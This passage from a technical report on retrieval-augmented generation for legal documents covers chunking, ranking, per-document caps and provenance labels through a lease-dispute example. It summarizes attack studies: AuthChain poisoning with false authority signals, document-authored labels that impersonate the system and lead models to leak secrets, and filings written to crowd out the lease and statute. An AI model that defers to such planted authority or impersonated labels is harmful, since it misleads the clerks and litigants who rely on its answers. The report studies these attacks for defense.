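Shrinking the chunks would also make layout manipulation easier, because this attack works by breaking up the true message, whereas poisoned text has to keep its message in one piece. A 128-character chunk is too short to hold the 120-token passage in the lease example.

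### Cutting along the document's own structure

The divisions in statutes and contracts show which text the drafters meant people to read together, and structure-aware chunking splits documents at those divisions. In the German tests, splitting by subsection and by whole section gave the highest recall over the first ten results, at 0.47 and 0.46, so even the best method missed more than half of the relevant sections. The difference between splitting by sentence and by whole section was not significant, but fixed windows and the more elaborate methods did significantly worse than whole sections.

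The simple methods were also cheap, as the figures from Prior and colleagues show:

| Splitting method | Time to build the index | Index size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows of 256, overlap 64 | 44 seconds | 14.7 MB |
| Whole sections | 51 seconds | 33.2 MB |
| Subsections | 2 min 57 s | 62.1 MB |
| Fixed windows of 16, overlap 4 | 10 min 25 s | 230.9 MB |
| Subsections, each with a context note from a language model | 38 min 8 s | 62.1 MB |
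| Boundaries chosen by a language model | 9 to 12 hours | 37.7 to 52.4 MB |

These recall scores do not show whether a rule and its exception stayed in the same chunk, because the researchers credited each match to the whole section it came from. Under section 122(1) of the code, for example, a person who cancels certain declarations must pay damages. Subsection 2 removes that liability if the injured party knew, or should have known, of the ground for cancelling. Subsection chunks scored highest, but they would separate these two provisions unless the system returned the entire section.

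Singh and colleagues' StrucChunk method keeps sections of up to 768 tokens whole. It starts each chunk with the section's place in the hierarchy, such as the name of the code, the chapter and the section number. If the section refers to other provisions, StrucChunk adds a 200-character summary of up to three of them.

Those summaries could help indirectly with the lease if clauses 14.1 and 14.4 ended up in separate chunks. Clause 14.1 doesn't refer to clause 14.4, so its chunk would gain nothing. But clause 14.4 names clause 14.1, so its chunk would gain a summary of the right to renew, and the system would be more likely to retrieve that chunk for a question about renewal.

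The published results look strong. For the statutes, the table gives the share of questions that had the right section in the first five results. For the contracts and privacy policies, it gives the share of the relevant text that appeared in the first eight retrieved chunks.

| Texts | Best method that ignores structure | StrucChunk |
|---|---|---|
| India's Code of Criminal Procedure | 55.7% | 80.4% |
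| India's Code of Civil Procedure | 15.8% | 25.9% |
| EU data protection regulation | 81.8% | 86.8% |
| Thai financial statutes | 59.4% | 85.6% |
| Contracts and privacy policies | 23.6% | 48.2% |

Most of the gain seems to come from cutting at section boundaries. On the Thai statutes, section chunks without any added text scored 86.1%, slightly more than StrucChunk. The added text raised the score from 81.3% to 83.2% on questions whose answers involved cross-references, but lowered it from 88.4% to 86.8% on the others.

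The apparent doubling on contracts is partly due to chunk length. Only 2.1% of the text in StrucChunk's first eight chunks was relevant. The baseline's chunks are shorter, and its first 32 had a similar share of relevant text, 1.9%, and contained 43.6% of all the relevant text. For about the same amount of retrieved text, StrucChunk's lead is closer to five percentage points than to 25. Singh and colleagues also claim to beat the published state of the art of 26.3%, but their comparison includes an earlier result of 34.5% from plain 500-character chunks with a different embedding model.

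The results also call for caution because the researchers wrote the Indian and EU questions themselves with AI assistance, and the paper still has "X/100" where it should report how often a second annotator agreed. They did not test answer quality. An earlier study they cite, on the Thai statutes, found that section chunks raised the score for final answers only from 0.722 to 0.739. The method takes little extra computing, though. The Code of Criminal Procedure needed 503 chunks instead of 491, and a laptop embedded them in about four minutes.

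Opposing parties' documents are harder to split correctly because the author chooses the structure. Inconsistent headings in the Code of Civil Procedure led the parser to misplace some provisions, even though nobody had formatted the code to confuse software. StrucChunk failed on about 74% of the questions about that code. Singh and colleagues expect the method to help less with documents that lack consistent numbering, such as judgments, but they have not tested this. Those documents would include many briefs.

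Copying headings into chunks can also place a party's claim above text that qualifies it. Kulkarni and colleagues insert the section heading into every small chunk to give it context. If a system did this with the landlord's brief, "Courts always enforce arrears clauses" would appear above every passage in that section, including the one where the landlord admits the disagreement. A safer but untested design would copy headings only from official texts and agreed contracts, and label passages from a brief with the filing party and paragraph number.

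### Adding a summary to every chunk

A system can also retrieve the right clause from the wrong contract. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, call this document-level retrieval mismatch and measure it as the share of retrieved chunks that come from a document other than the one containing the answer. In a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, an ordinary system had a mismatch rate of over 95%. If a landlord rents out a hundred shops on nearly identical leases, a system asked about one shop might retrieve clause 14.4 from a neighbor's lease, in which the parties had negotiated a grace period.

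One remedy for retrieval mismatches is summary-augmented chunking. A language model writes a summary of about 150 characters for each document, and the software puts it in front of every chunk from that document before embedding. In tests on contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch rate. With 500-character chunks, the average mismatch rate was 19.3%, and the search found 41.8% of the relevant text.

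The summary has to be short, because doubling it to 300 characters reduced the share of relevant text found to 37.8%. Summaries that followed legal experts' specifications contained more details that distinguish one contract from another, but generally gave worse results than generic summaries. Reuter and colleagues suspect that dense legal detail either matches too few questions or is too much for a small embedding model to compress. The method needs one extra model call per document, and each 500-character chunk grows by almost a third.

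Adding summaries does not reunite a rule with its exception. One test question asked whether an agreement with a company called Evelozcity let the recipient independently develop similar information. Without summaries, the system returned the title of another company's agreement. With them, it found the right agreement and the right list item, which describes information that the recipient "independently developed". But it missed the list's opening words, which exempt such information from the confidentiality obligations, and without them the item has no legal effect. The researchers counted this as a success, which is fair if the goal is only to find the right document.

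A summary of a hostile document might spread its claims to every chunk. If the model summarized the landlord's brief as "Brief showing that strict enforcement of arrears clauses is settled law", that summary would accompany even a neutral paragraph about rent payments. The brief's chunks might then rank higher in searches for any question about enforcement. If the system also passed the summaries to the answering model, that model could receive the claim once with each of the brief's chunks, as though several passages agreed.

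This is an inference, because Reuter and colleagues did not use hostile documents or test the effect on answers. They do warn that a strong summary could outweigh the chunk's own content. The danger may also be smaller than it sounds, since their generic summary of the Evelozcity agreement named the parties and the purpose and made no legal claims. But a brief is written to make legal claims, so its summary would be more likely to repeat them.

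An operator can reduce the risk by building the prefix from its own records, for instance "Landlord's brief, lease dispute, Unit 6", instead of asking a model to summarize what the landlord wrote. The operator can also use the prefix only for searching and remove it before the model reads the chunk. Prior and colleagues took a similar approach with their context notes, which changed only the embedded text.

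### Searching small chunks and returning the section

Parent retrieval searches small chunks of text and returns the larger chunks that contain them. In *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads*, the small chunks, or children, have about 320 tokens and the parents have up to 3,500. The system records each child's parent, so fetching the parent takes a single lookup. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) applies this idea to company filings, ranking each parent by its best-matching child and returning it only once. If the whole of clause 14 is a parent, a match on clause 14.1 also retrieves clause 14.4, even if 200 tokens of citations separate them.

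*Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) tested German statutes and found that moving from the matched unit to its parent mostly left the retrieval score unchanged. The score rose only when the matched unit was a subsection, whose parent is the entire section. In that study, searching whole sections worked worse than searching plain 100-word chunks, which conflicts with the result from Prior and colleagues. The conflict may not be real, because the two studies use different measures. Both results are compatible with searching subsections and returning sections.

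Kulkarni and colleagues offer the best evidence on answer quality. They tested 546 questions about legal and tax documents. They prepared 60 of these with experts, and the rest were synthetic questions checked by humans. Plain RAG gave 96 complete answers. LongRAG, an existing system with parent and child chunks, gave 182, and their own system gave between 193 and 205. However, LongRAG also filters and extracts information from what it retrieves, and their system also rewrites the question, so parent retrieval accounts for only part of the improvement.

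Their system also treats footnotes as separate chunks and links them to the parent text on the same page. If the search finds a footnote, the system retrieves the linked text and inserts the note into it. But if the search finds only the main text, this step does not add the note. In the tenant's brief, the footnote on clause 14.4 is many pages away from the opening argument, so a link by page would not connect them. To connect them, software would have to recognize that both passages discuss the same clause.

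The main drawback is the longer input. Eight full-size parents total 28,000 tokens, compared with 2,560 for eight children. Longer inputs are slower and more expensive to process, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of them.

Even a large parent can omit an exception that appears elsewhere in the document. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a question about all types of leave, when annual leave, sick leave and home leave each have their own heading. Returning the rest of the section on annual leave would not bring in the other two. The table shows which exceptions each method would retrieve along with the rule, as inferred from how the method works.

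| Where the exception is | Larger overlap | Returning the parent section | Adding text from cross-references |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a string citation in the same section | Only if the span is short enough | Yes | No |
| In another subclause of the same clause | Only if it is close | Yes, if the parent is the whole clause | Only if the rule names it |
| In a footnote many pages later | No | Only if the system links the note to the rule | No |
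| In a schedule that the rule names | No | No | Partly, as a short summary |
| In a schedule that the rule does not name | No | No | No |

For statutes and contracts, the most sensible default is to search subsections and return whole sections. The operator can add a reverse index of cross-references, so that retrieving clause 14.1 also retrieves any clause that refers to it by number. The index would catch clause 14.4 wherever the drafter put it, but it would miss an exception that describes the right to renew without mentioning clause 14.1 by number.

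When a question concerns a single document, the operator may not need to split it. Reuter and colleagues mention models that can read hundreds of thousands of tokens as an alternative to chunking. A thirty-page lease has perhaps 20,000 tokens, fewer than the eight parents above together contain, so the clerk's system could give the model the whole lease and search only the briefs and case law.

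## Choosing and labelling the passages the model receives

Even when the splitter keeps every clause whole, the model receives only the chunks that rank highest for the question. A party can write a filing whose chunks outrank the lease, the statute and the other side's argument without making a false statement. Its lawyer can repeat a proposition in several sections, phrase a heading like the question a reader will probably ask, or pack a paragraph with case names. Lawyers already do these things to persuade human readers.

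### How search responds to repetition, headings and case names

Keyword search commonly ranks chunks with a formula called BM25. For each word in the question, it multiplies the word's rarity in the collection (its idf) by a factor that grows with $f$, the number of times the word appears in the chunk. In a chunk of average length, with a common setting, the word contributes

$$\text{idf} \times \frac{2.2\,f}{f + 1.2}$$

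Repeating a word within a chunk soon adds little, since one appearance gives a factor of 1 and six give only 1.83. Restating a claim in six sections works better, because each section can become a separate chunk with its own full score. Words in a heading count like any others. Case names are rare, so they carry a lot of weight, but only if the question contains them. A paragraph that lists ten case names can match questions about any of them, even if it barely discusses the cases.

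Some systems rewrite the question before searching and can add names the user never typed. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), a study of commercial questions, found that ChatGPT added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28% of its search queries. We can infer that a legal tool might add a famous case in the same way, which would favor filings that cite it.

In embedding search, six restatements of a claim get nearly identical vectors, so if one ranks high, the others probably will too. A heading such as "May a tenant in arrears renew?" nearly repeats the clerk's question and so raises its chunk in the ranking. A long list of case names may move the chunk's vector away from the rule the cases support, although repeating a name that appears in the question can raise the chunk's rank.

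*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) measured several such effects, using 250 factual questions for each comparison. The embedding models gave higher scores to documents that were short, had relevant text near the beginning, repeated names or matched the question's spelling exactly. For a question about who published a video game, a text that repeated the game's title without naming the publisher scored higher than one that named the publisher among unrelated sentences. When a document without the answer combined several of these features, even the best models ranked the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. The study tested older embedding models on encyclopedia text, so current legal systems may do better.

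A reranker reads the question and a chunk together. Nie and colleagues explain that rerankers tend to favor self-contained passages that directly answer the question. A paragraph of bare case names should therefore score lower. But "A tenant in arrears may not renew" in the landlord's brief answers the clerk's question more directly than clause 14.4 does. A typical reranker also scores each chunk separately, so it can give high scores to all six restatements. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that inserting a question, its key terms or unrelated sentences into a passage can mislead embedding models, rerankers and language models that judge relevance.

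### Five places and one repetitive filing

Suppose the clerk's system gives the model five chunks, and the landlord's lawyer has repeated in six sections that a tenant in arrears may not renew. The system also stores clause 14 of the lease, the tenant's waiver argument and a statute about accepting late rent. The scores in this example are invented.

| Rank | Chunk | Score | No cap | Two chunks per document |
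|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Landlord's brief, section 1 | 0.86 | Included | Included |
| 2 | Landlord's brief, section 4 | 0.85 | Included | Included |
| 3 | Landlord's brief, section 2 | 0.84 | Included | |
| 4 | Landlord's brief, section 6 | 0.83 | Included | |
| 5 | Landlord's brief, section 3 | 0.82 | Included | |
| 6 | Landlord's brief, section 5 | 0.81 | | |
| 7 | Lease, clause 14 | 0.78 | | Included |
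| 8 | Tenant's brief, waiver | 0.74 | | Included |
| 9 | Statute on late rent | 0.71 | | Included |

Without a cap, the model receives five versions of one party's argument and might treat them as five sources that agree. With a cap of two, the system goes down the list and skips any chunk from a document that already has two places. The list must be long enough for this, because if the system retrieved only the top five chunks and then applied the cap, two would remain and the lease would still be missing. The system should also apply the cap after reranking, since the reranker could otherwise fill the places with chunks from the same brief again.

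The operator has to decide what counts as a document. A landlord's lawyer who files a brief, a witness statement and a proposed order could get two chunks from each and still take all five places. A single cap on all of one side's arguments would prevent this. Both sides also attached the lease to their filings. If the system treats an attachment as part of the brief, the landlord's arguments could use up the allowance and exclude clause 14. The intake step should therefore separate attachments from briefs. The system can then compare the two copies of the lease word for word and keep one. It should tell the clerk about any differences.

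A cap also doesn't prevent the mix-ups between near-identical contracts that Reuter and colleagues measured, because each contract is a separate document. The system should restrict contract searches to the right lease before ranking results.

Another way to reduce repetition is maximal marginal relevance, which penalizes a chunk for resembling those already selected. If $S$ is the set of selected chunks, the system next picks the chunk $c$ with the highest value of

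$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,c) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\text{sim}(c,s)$$

The operator chooses $\lambda$, the weight on relevance. Suppose it is 0.7, the system has already selected section 1 of the landlord's brief, and section 4 has a similarity of 0.97 to section 1. Section 4 then scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.97, or 0.304. If clause 14 has a similarity of only 0.60 to section 1, it scores 0.366 and is selected next. Removing only near-verbatim copies is safer than applying this penalty, because "may renew" and "may not renew" can have very similar vectors, and the penalty could remove the opposing view or an exception.

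Caps can also remove passages the model needs. Suppose one long judgment answers the waiver question. It states the test in paragraph 20, applies it to late rent in paragraph 34, adds an exception in paragraph 41 and limits the ruling to shops in paragraph 52. A cap of two would drop two of these paragraphs, perhaps including the exception, and replace them with passages from weaker sources. The model could then receive the rule without its exception, even though the judgment had been split correctly.

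A sensible compromise is to cap the number of passages taken from the parties' arguments but exempt judgments, statutes and signed contracts. If several passages from one judgment rank high, the system can also search that judgment again and give the model more of it. The exemption works only if the system can tell which documents really are judgments. The studies discussed here did not test caps on legal documents, so an operator should compare answers with and without a cap, including on questions that a single judgment answers.

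### Do added citations make a page more visible?

If citations made a document more likely to be selected for the model, a long string citation could help a party even if nobody read the cases. The closest evidence concerns web publishers who want AI search engines to mention their pages. According to *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), early research found that adding quotations, statistics or citations could each make a page roughly 25% to 40% more visible. Later results are much less encouraging.

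Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, had a language model add references to product descriptions, web pages, news articles and other texts. They checked whether GPT-4o-mini cited the edited version earlier in its answer than the original. For comparison, they moved an unedited document to the top of the model's input. The table shows how many places earlier, on average, the model cited the document.

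| Type of text | References added | Moved to the top of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products | −0.01 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 0.04 | 1.89 |
| Books | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Web pages | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| News | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Debates | −0.15 | 1.54 |

Adding references did not significantly help in any of the six domains, and it did not help with Claude 3.5 Haiku either. Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure. The earlier study counted how many words of the answer discussed a page, and that number can rise without the model citing the page any sooner. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) found that researchers use "visibility" for at least nine different quantities.

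Evidence from working search engines supports this. Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days and, in the larger of their two markets, compared pages within the same website. Pages got about 15.5% more citations for each standard deviation increase in how closely their best paragraph matched users' questions, and 14.1% more for the same increase in how closely their title matched. Outbound links and the number of headings had no reliable effect. Pages with blocks of frequently asked questions got 18.1% more citations in comparisons between different websites, but not in comparisons within the same website.

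Retrieval mattered more than any of these features. Every page that ChatGPT cited in the replays came from its own search, and a page that several of its searches returned had 10.8 times the odds of being cited. A filing that matches several rewordings of a legal question might also be more likely to be cited.

These are associations from commercial questions, and web links differ from legal citations. Puerto and colleagues excluded malicious edits from their study. Still, the results suggest that a filing gains more places by matching the question than by citing many sources. They don't show how much a model relies on a passage with citations once it receives the passage.

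The order of the selected passages can also affect which ones the model cites. Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in different orders. The small GPT model they tested cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while the small Gemini model showed no such difference. An operator could therefore put the lease and the statute before the briefs, regardless of their scores, though nobody seems to have tested this on legal questions.

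### AuthChain: high rank and apparent authority in one document

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) tested AuthChain, an attack that adds signs of authority, such as an institution's endorsement and a recent date, to text that closely matches a question. For each of 300 general-knowledge questions, the researchers planted one document with a false answer in a large collection. The retriever passed the top five documents to one of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. An attack succeeded if the model's response contained the false answer.

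The average success rates on the three question sets were 87.0%, 81.5% and 77.8%. The paper reports gains of 21.7% to 46.5% over two earlier methods that also planted a single document. These are percentage-point differences, and the largest in the paper's detailed results is 45.5.

The researchers also tested the ingredients separately. On two of the question sets, documents with only the authority text reached the top five for 68% and 65% of questions, compared with 91% and 94% for the full AuthChain documents. This fits the evidence from web search, since signs of authority secured a high rank less reliably than text built around the question. Across all models and questions, each ingredient alone succeeded about 64% of the time, and the two together 82%.

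Surrounding the false document with accurate ones did not always stop it from misleading the model. In another experiment, the researchers used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and changed the answers in genuine documents. When three quarters of the documents were correct, the altered ones misled three GPT models in about 9% of cases on average. Adding signs of authority raised this to about 45%. A cap that reserves three of five places for other sources would therefore prevent one source from crowding out the rest, but its two remaining passages might still mislead the model.

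The researchers tried two defenses against AuthChain. InstructRAG has the model choose an answer by explaining how the retrieved documents support it. AstuteRAG has the model check the documents against its own knowledge. AuthChain still succeeded in about 42% of cases with InstructRAG and 33% with AstuteRAG, averaged over all models and question sets. AstuteRAG would probably help less in the lease dispute, because the model has no prior knowledge of a private lease.

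The test questions were factual and mostly unlike legal ones, and the models are now old. The researchers did not test collections with strict controls on who can add documents, or the combination of chunking and reranking that defeated most of the older attacks in Nie and colleagues' tests. Earlier conversation on the same topic weakened AuthChain, cutting its success rates on GPT-3.5 to between 54% and 61%. The researchers recommend, among other countermeasures, judging the evidence and its source rather than relying on a document's claimed authority.

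### Why the document cannot supply its own label

A brief's author controls all of its text, so a heading such as "Summary of binding authority" shows only what the author wants readers to believe. Provenance labels therefore have to come from the system's own records, and the model needs a way to distinguish them from similar words inside a passage.

In a June preprint, *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, Zhu (2026) tested what happens when a document imitates the system's labels. Zhu put made-up secrets, such as fake access keys, into documents and instructed the models not to reveal them. Some documents also contained labels that claimed official status or permission to quote, but gave no commands. Zhu measured how often a model revealed all or part of the secret, usually over 200 trials per condition.

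Zhu tested false labels in four pipelines. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most effective label raised the disclosure rate from 1.5% or less to 24.0% when the document was put straight into the input, 3.0% with keyword search, 47.0% with a hybrid search that used embeddings, and 41.5% with a setup in the style of LangChain, a popular framework for building RAG systems. Zhu suspects that keyword search gave the lowest rate because chunking separated the label from the secret.

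Source separation was the most consistent countermeasure. The prompt keeps the system's text apart from the documents and tells the model that any labels, metadata or policies inside them are data and cannot change the system's rules. These are the disclosure rates with hybrid search:

| Model | No false label | Most effective false label | Source separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
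| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 90.0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |

Separation worked well on some models, but disclosure rates remained very high for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-4.7, which revealed most of the secrets even without false labels. A general warning was less reliable. It reduced disclosure by DeepSeek V4 Pro from 20.67% to 13.17% in one test, but raised Qwen's average from 85.4% to 93.5%.

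Zhu also moved the same claim of authority to different parts of the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the secret in 25.0% of trials when the claim appeared as the document's metadata, but never when it appeared as quoted document text. No claim in the document led Gemini 3.1 Pro Low to reveal the secret, but it did so in 87.0% of trials when the claim was in the system's own text. In a legal retrieval system, the model should rely on the system's labels over the document's. However, mistakes in the system's labels could then do serious damage, for instance if someone records the landlord's brief as a judgment.

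Zhu's study measured leaked secrets, not legal errors, and false labels worked best when the user asked for an exact copy of the text. The rates could also change between runs. In the LangChain setup, Gemini's disclosure rate with a label claiming official status was 0% in one run and 29.0% in another. Zhu tested no production systems and accessed several models through intermediaries. It is an inference that a model would mistake "binding authority" in a brief for the system's view of the law, but it is close enough to Zhu's results to justify separating the brief's wording from the system's view.

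### A labelling scheme for legal passages

The scheme below is a proposal based on these findings and on what a lawyer needs to know to weigh a passage.

| Field | What it records | Where the system gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who supplied the file and how | Filing receipt, upload log or official database |
| Author's role | Court, legislature, contracting parties, one party's lawyer, witness or publisher | Official database or a person at intake |
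| Court | The court that wrote the decision, and whether a panel or the full court sat | Official database, with the field blank for briefs |
| Date | When the court decided, the party filed or the version took effect | Court, legislative or contract records |
| Status | Law in force, signed contract, argument, evidence or unknown | Official database or contract records, plus a check on later treatment for cases |
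| Place in the document | Clause, page, footnote, majority opinion or dissent | The system's parser, with checks on important documents |

Software should not fill in the court field by searching the text, because a brief usually names the court on its first page and could be mislabelled as the court's own writing. The status field needs an "unknown" option, since a guess would look as reliable as a checked fact. The parser has to take a passage's location from the document itself, so it should record only page and clause numbers where possible.

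A quotation should keep the label of the document that contains it. If the tenant's brief quotes clause 14.1, the passage should still be labelled as argument, and the system should fetch the clause from the lease itself. Labels of 40 tokens on each of five passages add only 200 tokens to the model's input. The main expense is having people classify attachments, letters and other documents that no official database covers.

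Suppose the system has applied the cap and selected clause 14, the statute, one passage from the tenant's brief and two from the landlord's. Without labels, the model might receive this:

> The tenant may renew by written notice. Clause 14.1 does not apply to a tenant in arrears. Accepting late rent does not by itself waive a term of a lease. The landlord waived clause 14.4 by accepting late rent for years. Summary of binding authority: a tenant in arrears has no right to renew. Strict enforcement of arrears clauses is settled law.

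Nothing here shows that the third sentence is a statute and the last one is the landlord's opinion. The model could report the waiver as a fact or the landlord's summary as the law. With labels, each passage arrives with a separate record:

| System's label | Passage |
|---|---|
| Lease for Unit 6; signed by both parties; no court; March 1, 2021; signed contract, no amendment on file; clauses 14.1 and 14.4 | "The tenant may renew by written notice. Clause 14.1 does not apply to a tenant in arrears." |
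| Official code; legislature; no court; version checked October 5, 2026; law in force; section 12 | "Accepting late rent does not by itself waive a term of a lease." |
| Filed by the tenant; tenant's lawyer; no court; September 14, 2026; argument; page 2 | "The landlord waived clause 14.4 by accepting late rent for years." |
| Filed by the landlord; landlord's lawyer; no court; September 21, 2026; argument; page 5 | "Summary of binding authority: a tenant in arrears has no right to renew." |
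| Filed by the landlord; landlord's lawyer; no court; September 21, 2026; argument; page 1 | "Strict enforcement of arrears clauses is settled law." |

The model can now answer that clause 14.4 bars renewal, that the tenant claims waiver, and that under the statute accepting late rent is not by itself a waiver. It can also attribute the claim about settled law to the landlord and tell the clerk that none of the five passages comes from a court.

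A model might not use the labels this way. When Chen and Koudas revealed the publishers of product information to two small models, the rankings changed only 1.3 and 1.6 times as much as when they repeated the same prompt. Those labels gave only the publisher's name, without explaining why it mattered, so fuller legal labels may work better. The system can also show each label beside the passage that the answer cites, so that the clerk sees "argument, landlord's lawyer" even if the model ignores it.

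## Limiting the weight a model gives to signs of authority

A provenance label can mark "settled law" as the landlord's opinion, but the model may still give the phrase weight. Suppose the landlord's lawyer adds five case citations after it, and the system holds none of the judgments. The citations then show only that the lawyer claims the cases support the landlord. If they change the model's answer, the model is relying on judgments it has not read.

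Experiments on this kind of deference seem to contradict each other. In some, a one-line note overturns most of a model's correct answers, but in the largest, citations barely affect legal claims. None tested a legal retrieval system on real briefs, so applying any of the results to the lease dispute is an inference.

### Why a citation might sway a model

Models may favor answers with references because their training rewarded such answers. Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues suggested this in 2024 after asking models to choose the better of two answers, with a fake reference added to the weaker one. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, Claude 3 Opus switched to the answer with the reference in 70% of cases, GPT-4 in 66% and GPT-4o in 32%. Human judges switched in 37%, no more often than random choice would. The models are long out of date, and the training explanation is still a conjecture.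 Testing it would require training two otherwise identical models, one with that reward and one without.

Models defer to whatever text they receive. RAG depends on this to some extent, since the operator wants the model to rely on the retrieved statute over its own memory. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of this deference. Kumar and Chopra identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that appears when a source endorses an answer, then added it artificially when the prompt mentioned no source. Four of the five open models they tested switched from correct to wrong answers, at rates between 16.1% for Qwen3.5 and 58.8% for OLMo-3.1. The pattern can therefore cause deference, but how the models acquired it remains a conjecture.

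This pattern is partly separate from the better-known tendency to agree with the user. In three of the open models, removing the pattern linked to a source's endorsement reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the pattern linked to a user's endorsement reduced that agreement by at most 11 points. A model trained not to flatter users may therefore still defer to documents.

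A third possibility is that the model relies on the citation because it cannot look up the source. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Claude Opus 5 had to give the color code assigned to an item or abstain, and a record in the conversation sometimes supplied a wrong code. In one experiment, the model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes. But that run also had different instructions and took place at a different time, so Bronder does not claim that the tool caused the improvement.

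Lack of access can't be the whole explanation. In Kumar and Chopra's main test, the models had already answered the trivia questions correctly without help, yet most models abandoned many of those answers.

### A note that endorses the wrong answer

That test added a note to each trivia question: "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the note switched to the wrong answer.

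| Model | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |

Kumar and Chopra treat Gemini's resistance as a real difference between models because the same prompt influenced the other seven. However, their software could parse only about 77% of Gemini's responses, compared with over 90% for the others.

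A note that names an answer might influence a model even without claiming authority. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the same wrong answer in the note and varied the wording. All five open models flipped to the wrong answer least often when the suggestion was hedged and most often when the note mentioned a verified source. Gemma's wrong-answer rate was about 13% with the hedged note, 21% with a plain assertion and 66% to 67% with two versions that mentioned a verified source. For Gemma at least, the claim of authority had a much larger effect than the suggestion.

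The effect also depended on who endorsed the wrong answer. Grok's wrong-answer rate rose by 0.8 percentage points when a user who claimed to be a domain expert gave the wrong answer, and by 79.6 points when the verified source gave it. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 3.1 points with the user and rose by 34.5 points with the source. The difference was smaller for Qwen3.5, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both.

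In a further test, closer to legal retrieval, the researchers put the endorsement inside a block that looked like a retrieved document, without running a search. Across four open models, wrong-answer rates ranged from 41% to 70%, compared with 83% to 98% when the endorsement was a separate note. A document's claim about itself may therefore influence models less than a note added to the prompt, but they still often followed it.

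The instructions around a document may matter more than its format. In two of Bronder's experiments, Claude Opus 5 adopted false codes from a tool result (a message carrying software output) in 14 of 24 trials and later in 7 of 24, but never from an earlier message of its own. Bronder then announced two records in advance, told the model to inspect both, and put the false code in either the tool result or ordinary text. The model adopted it in 57 of 60 trials from the tool result and in all 60 from the text. By analogy, a prompt instructing a legal model to answer from "the authorities below" may give a brief more weight than the brief's own wording does.

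Bronder used one model and one artificial task. The conversation contained no evidence that the code was wrong, so adopting it could have been a sensible way to complete the task.

### Legislation with altered content

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested deference with actual legal texts. They used an AI model to help write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the two relevant acts, and then with altered versions of those acts. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between provisions, or added distracting information. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, for comparison, the altered-text result from a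 parallel medical test.

| Model | Law, no text | Law, correct text | Law, altered text | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
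| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered texts steered most models toward particular wrong answers. Even when the researchers altered only a fifth of the supplied text, GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7%, below the 53.9% it scored with no text.

Molfetta and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusions that law is especially vulnerable and that larger models resist less. Four of the seven models did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones, and the contrast between law and medicine comes mainly from the GPT-OSS models. Llama-3.1 8B held up best against altered legal texts, but it also gained least from correct ones, so it may have relied less on the documents. Within the Qwen family, the larger model did slightly better with altered legal texts.

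The experiment measures trust in supplied text, which is not quite the same as deference to a citation. The altered acts contained false law, whereas a misleading brief often adds impressive references to a claim and leaves the real statute unchanged. The researchers did not present the same false rule in an unofficial-looking document, which would have shown how much the official appearance contributed. Their format tests changed the multiple-choice questions, for example by relabeling the options, so they are not evidence about the layout of briefs.

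### Titles and framing in legal cases

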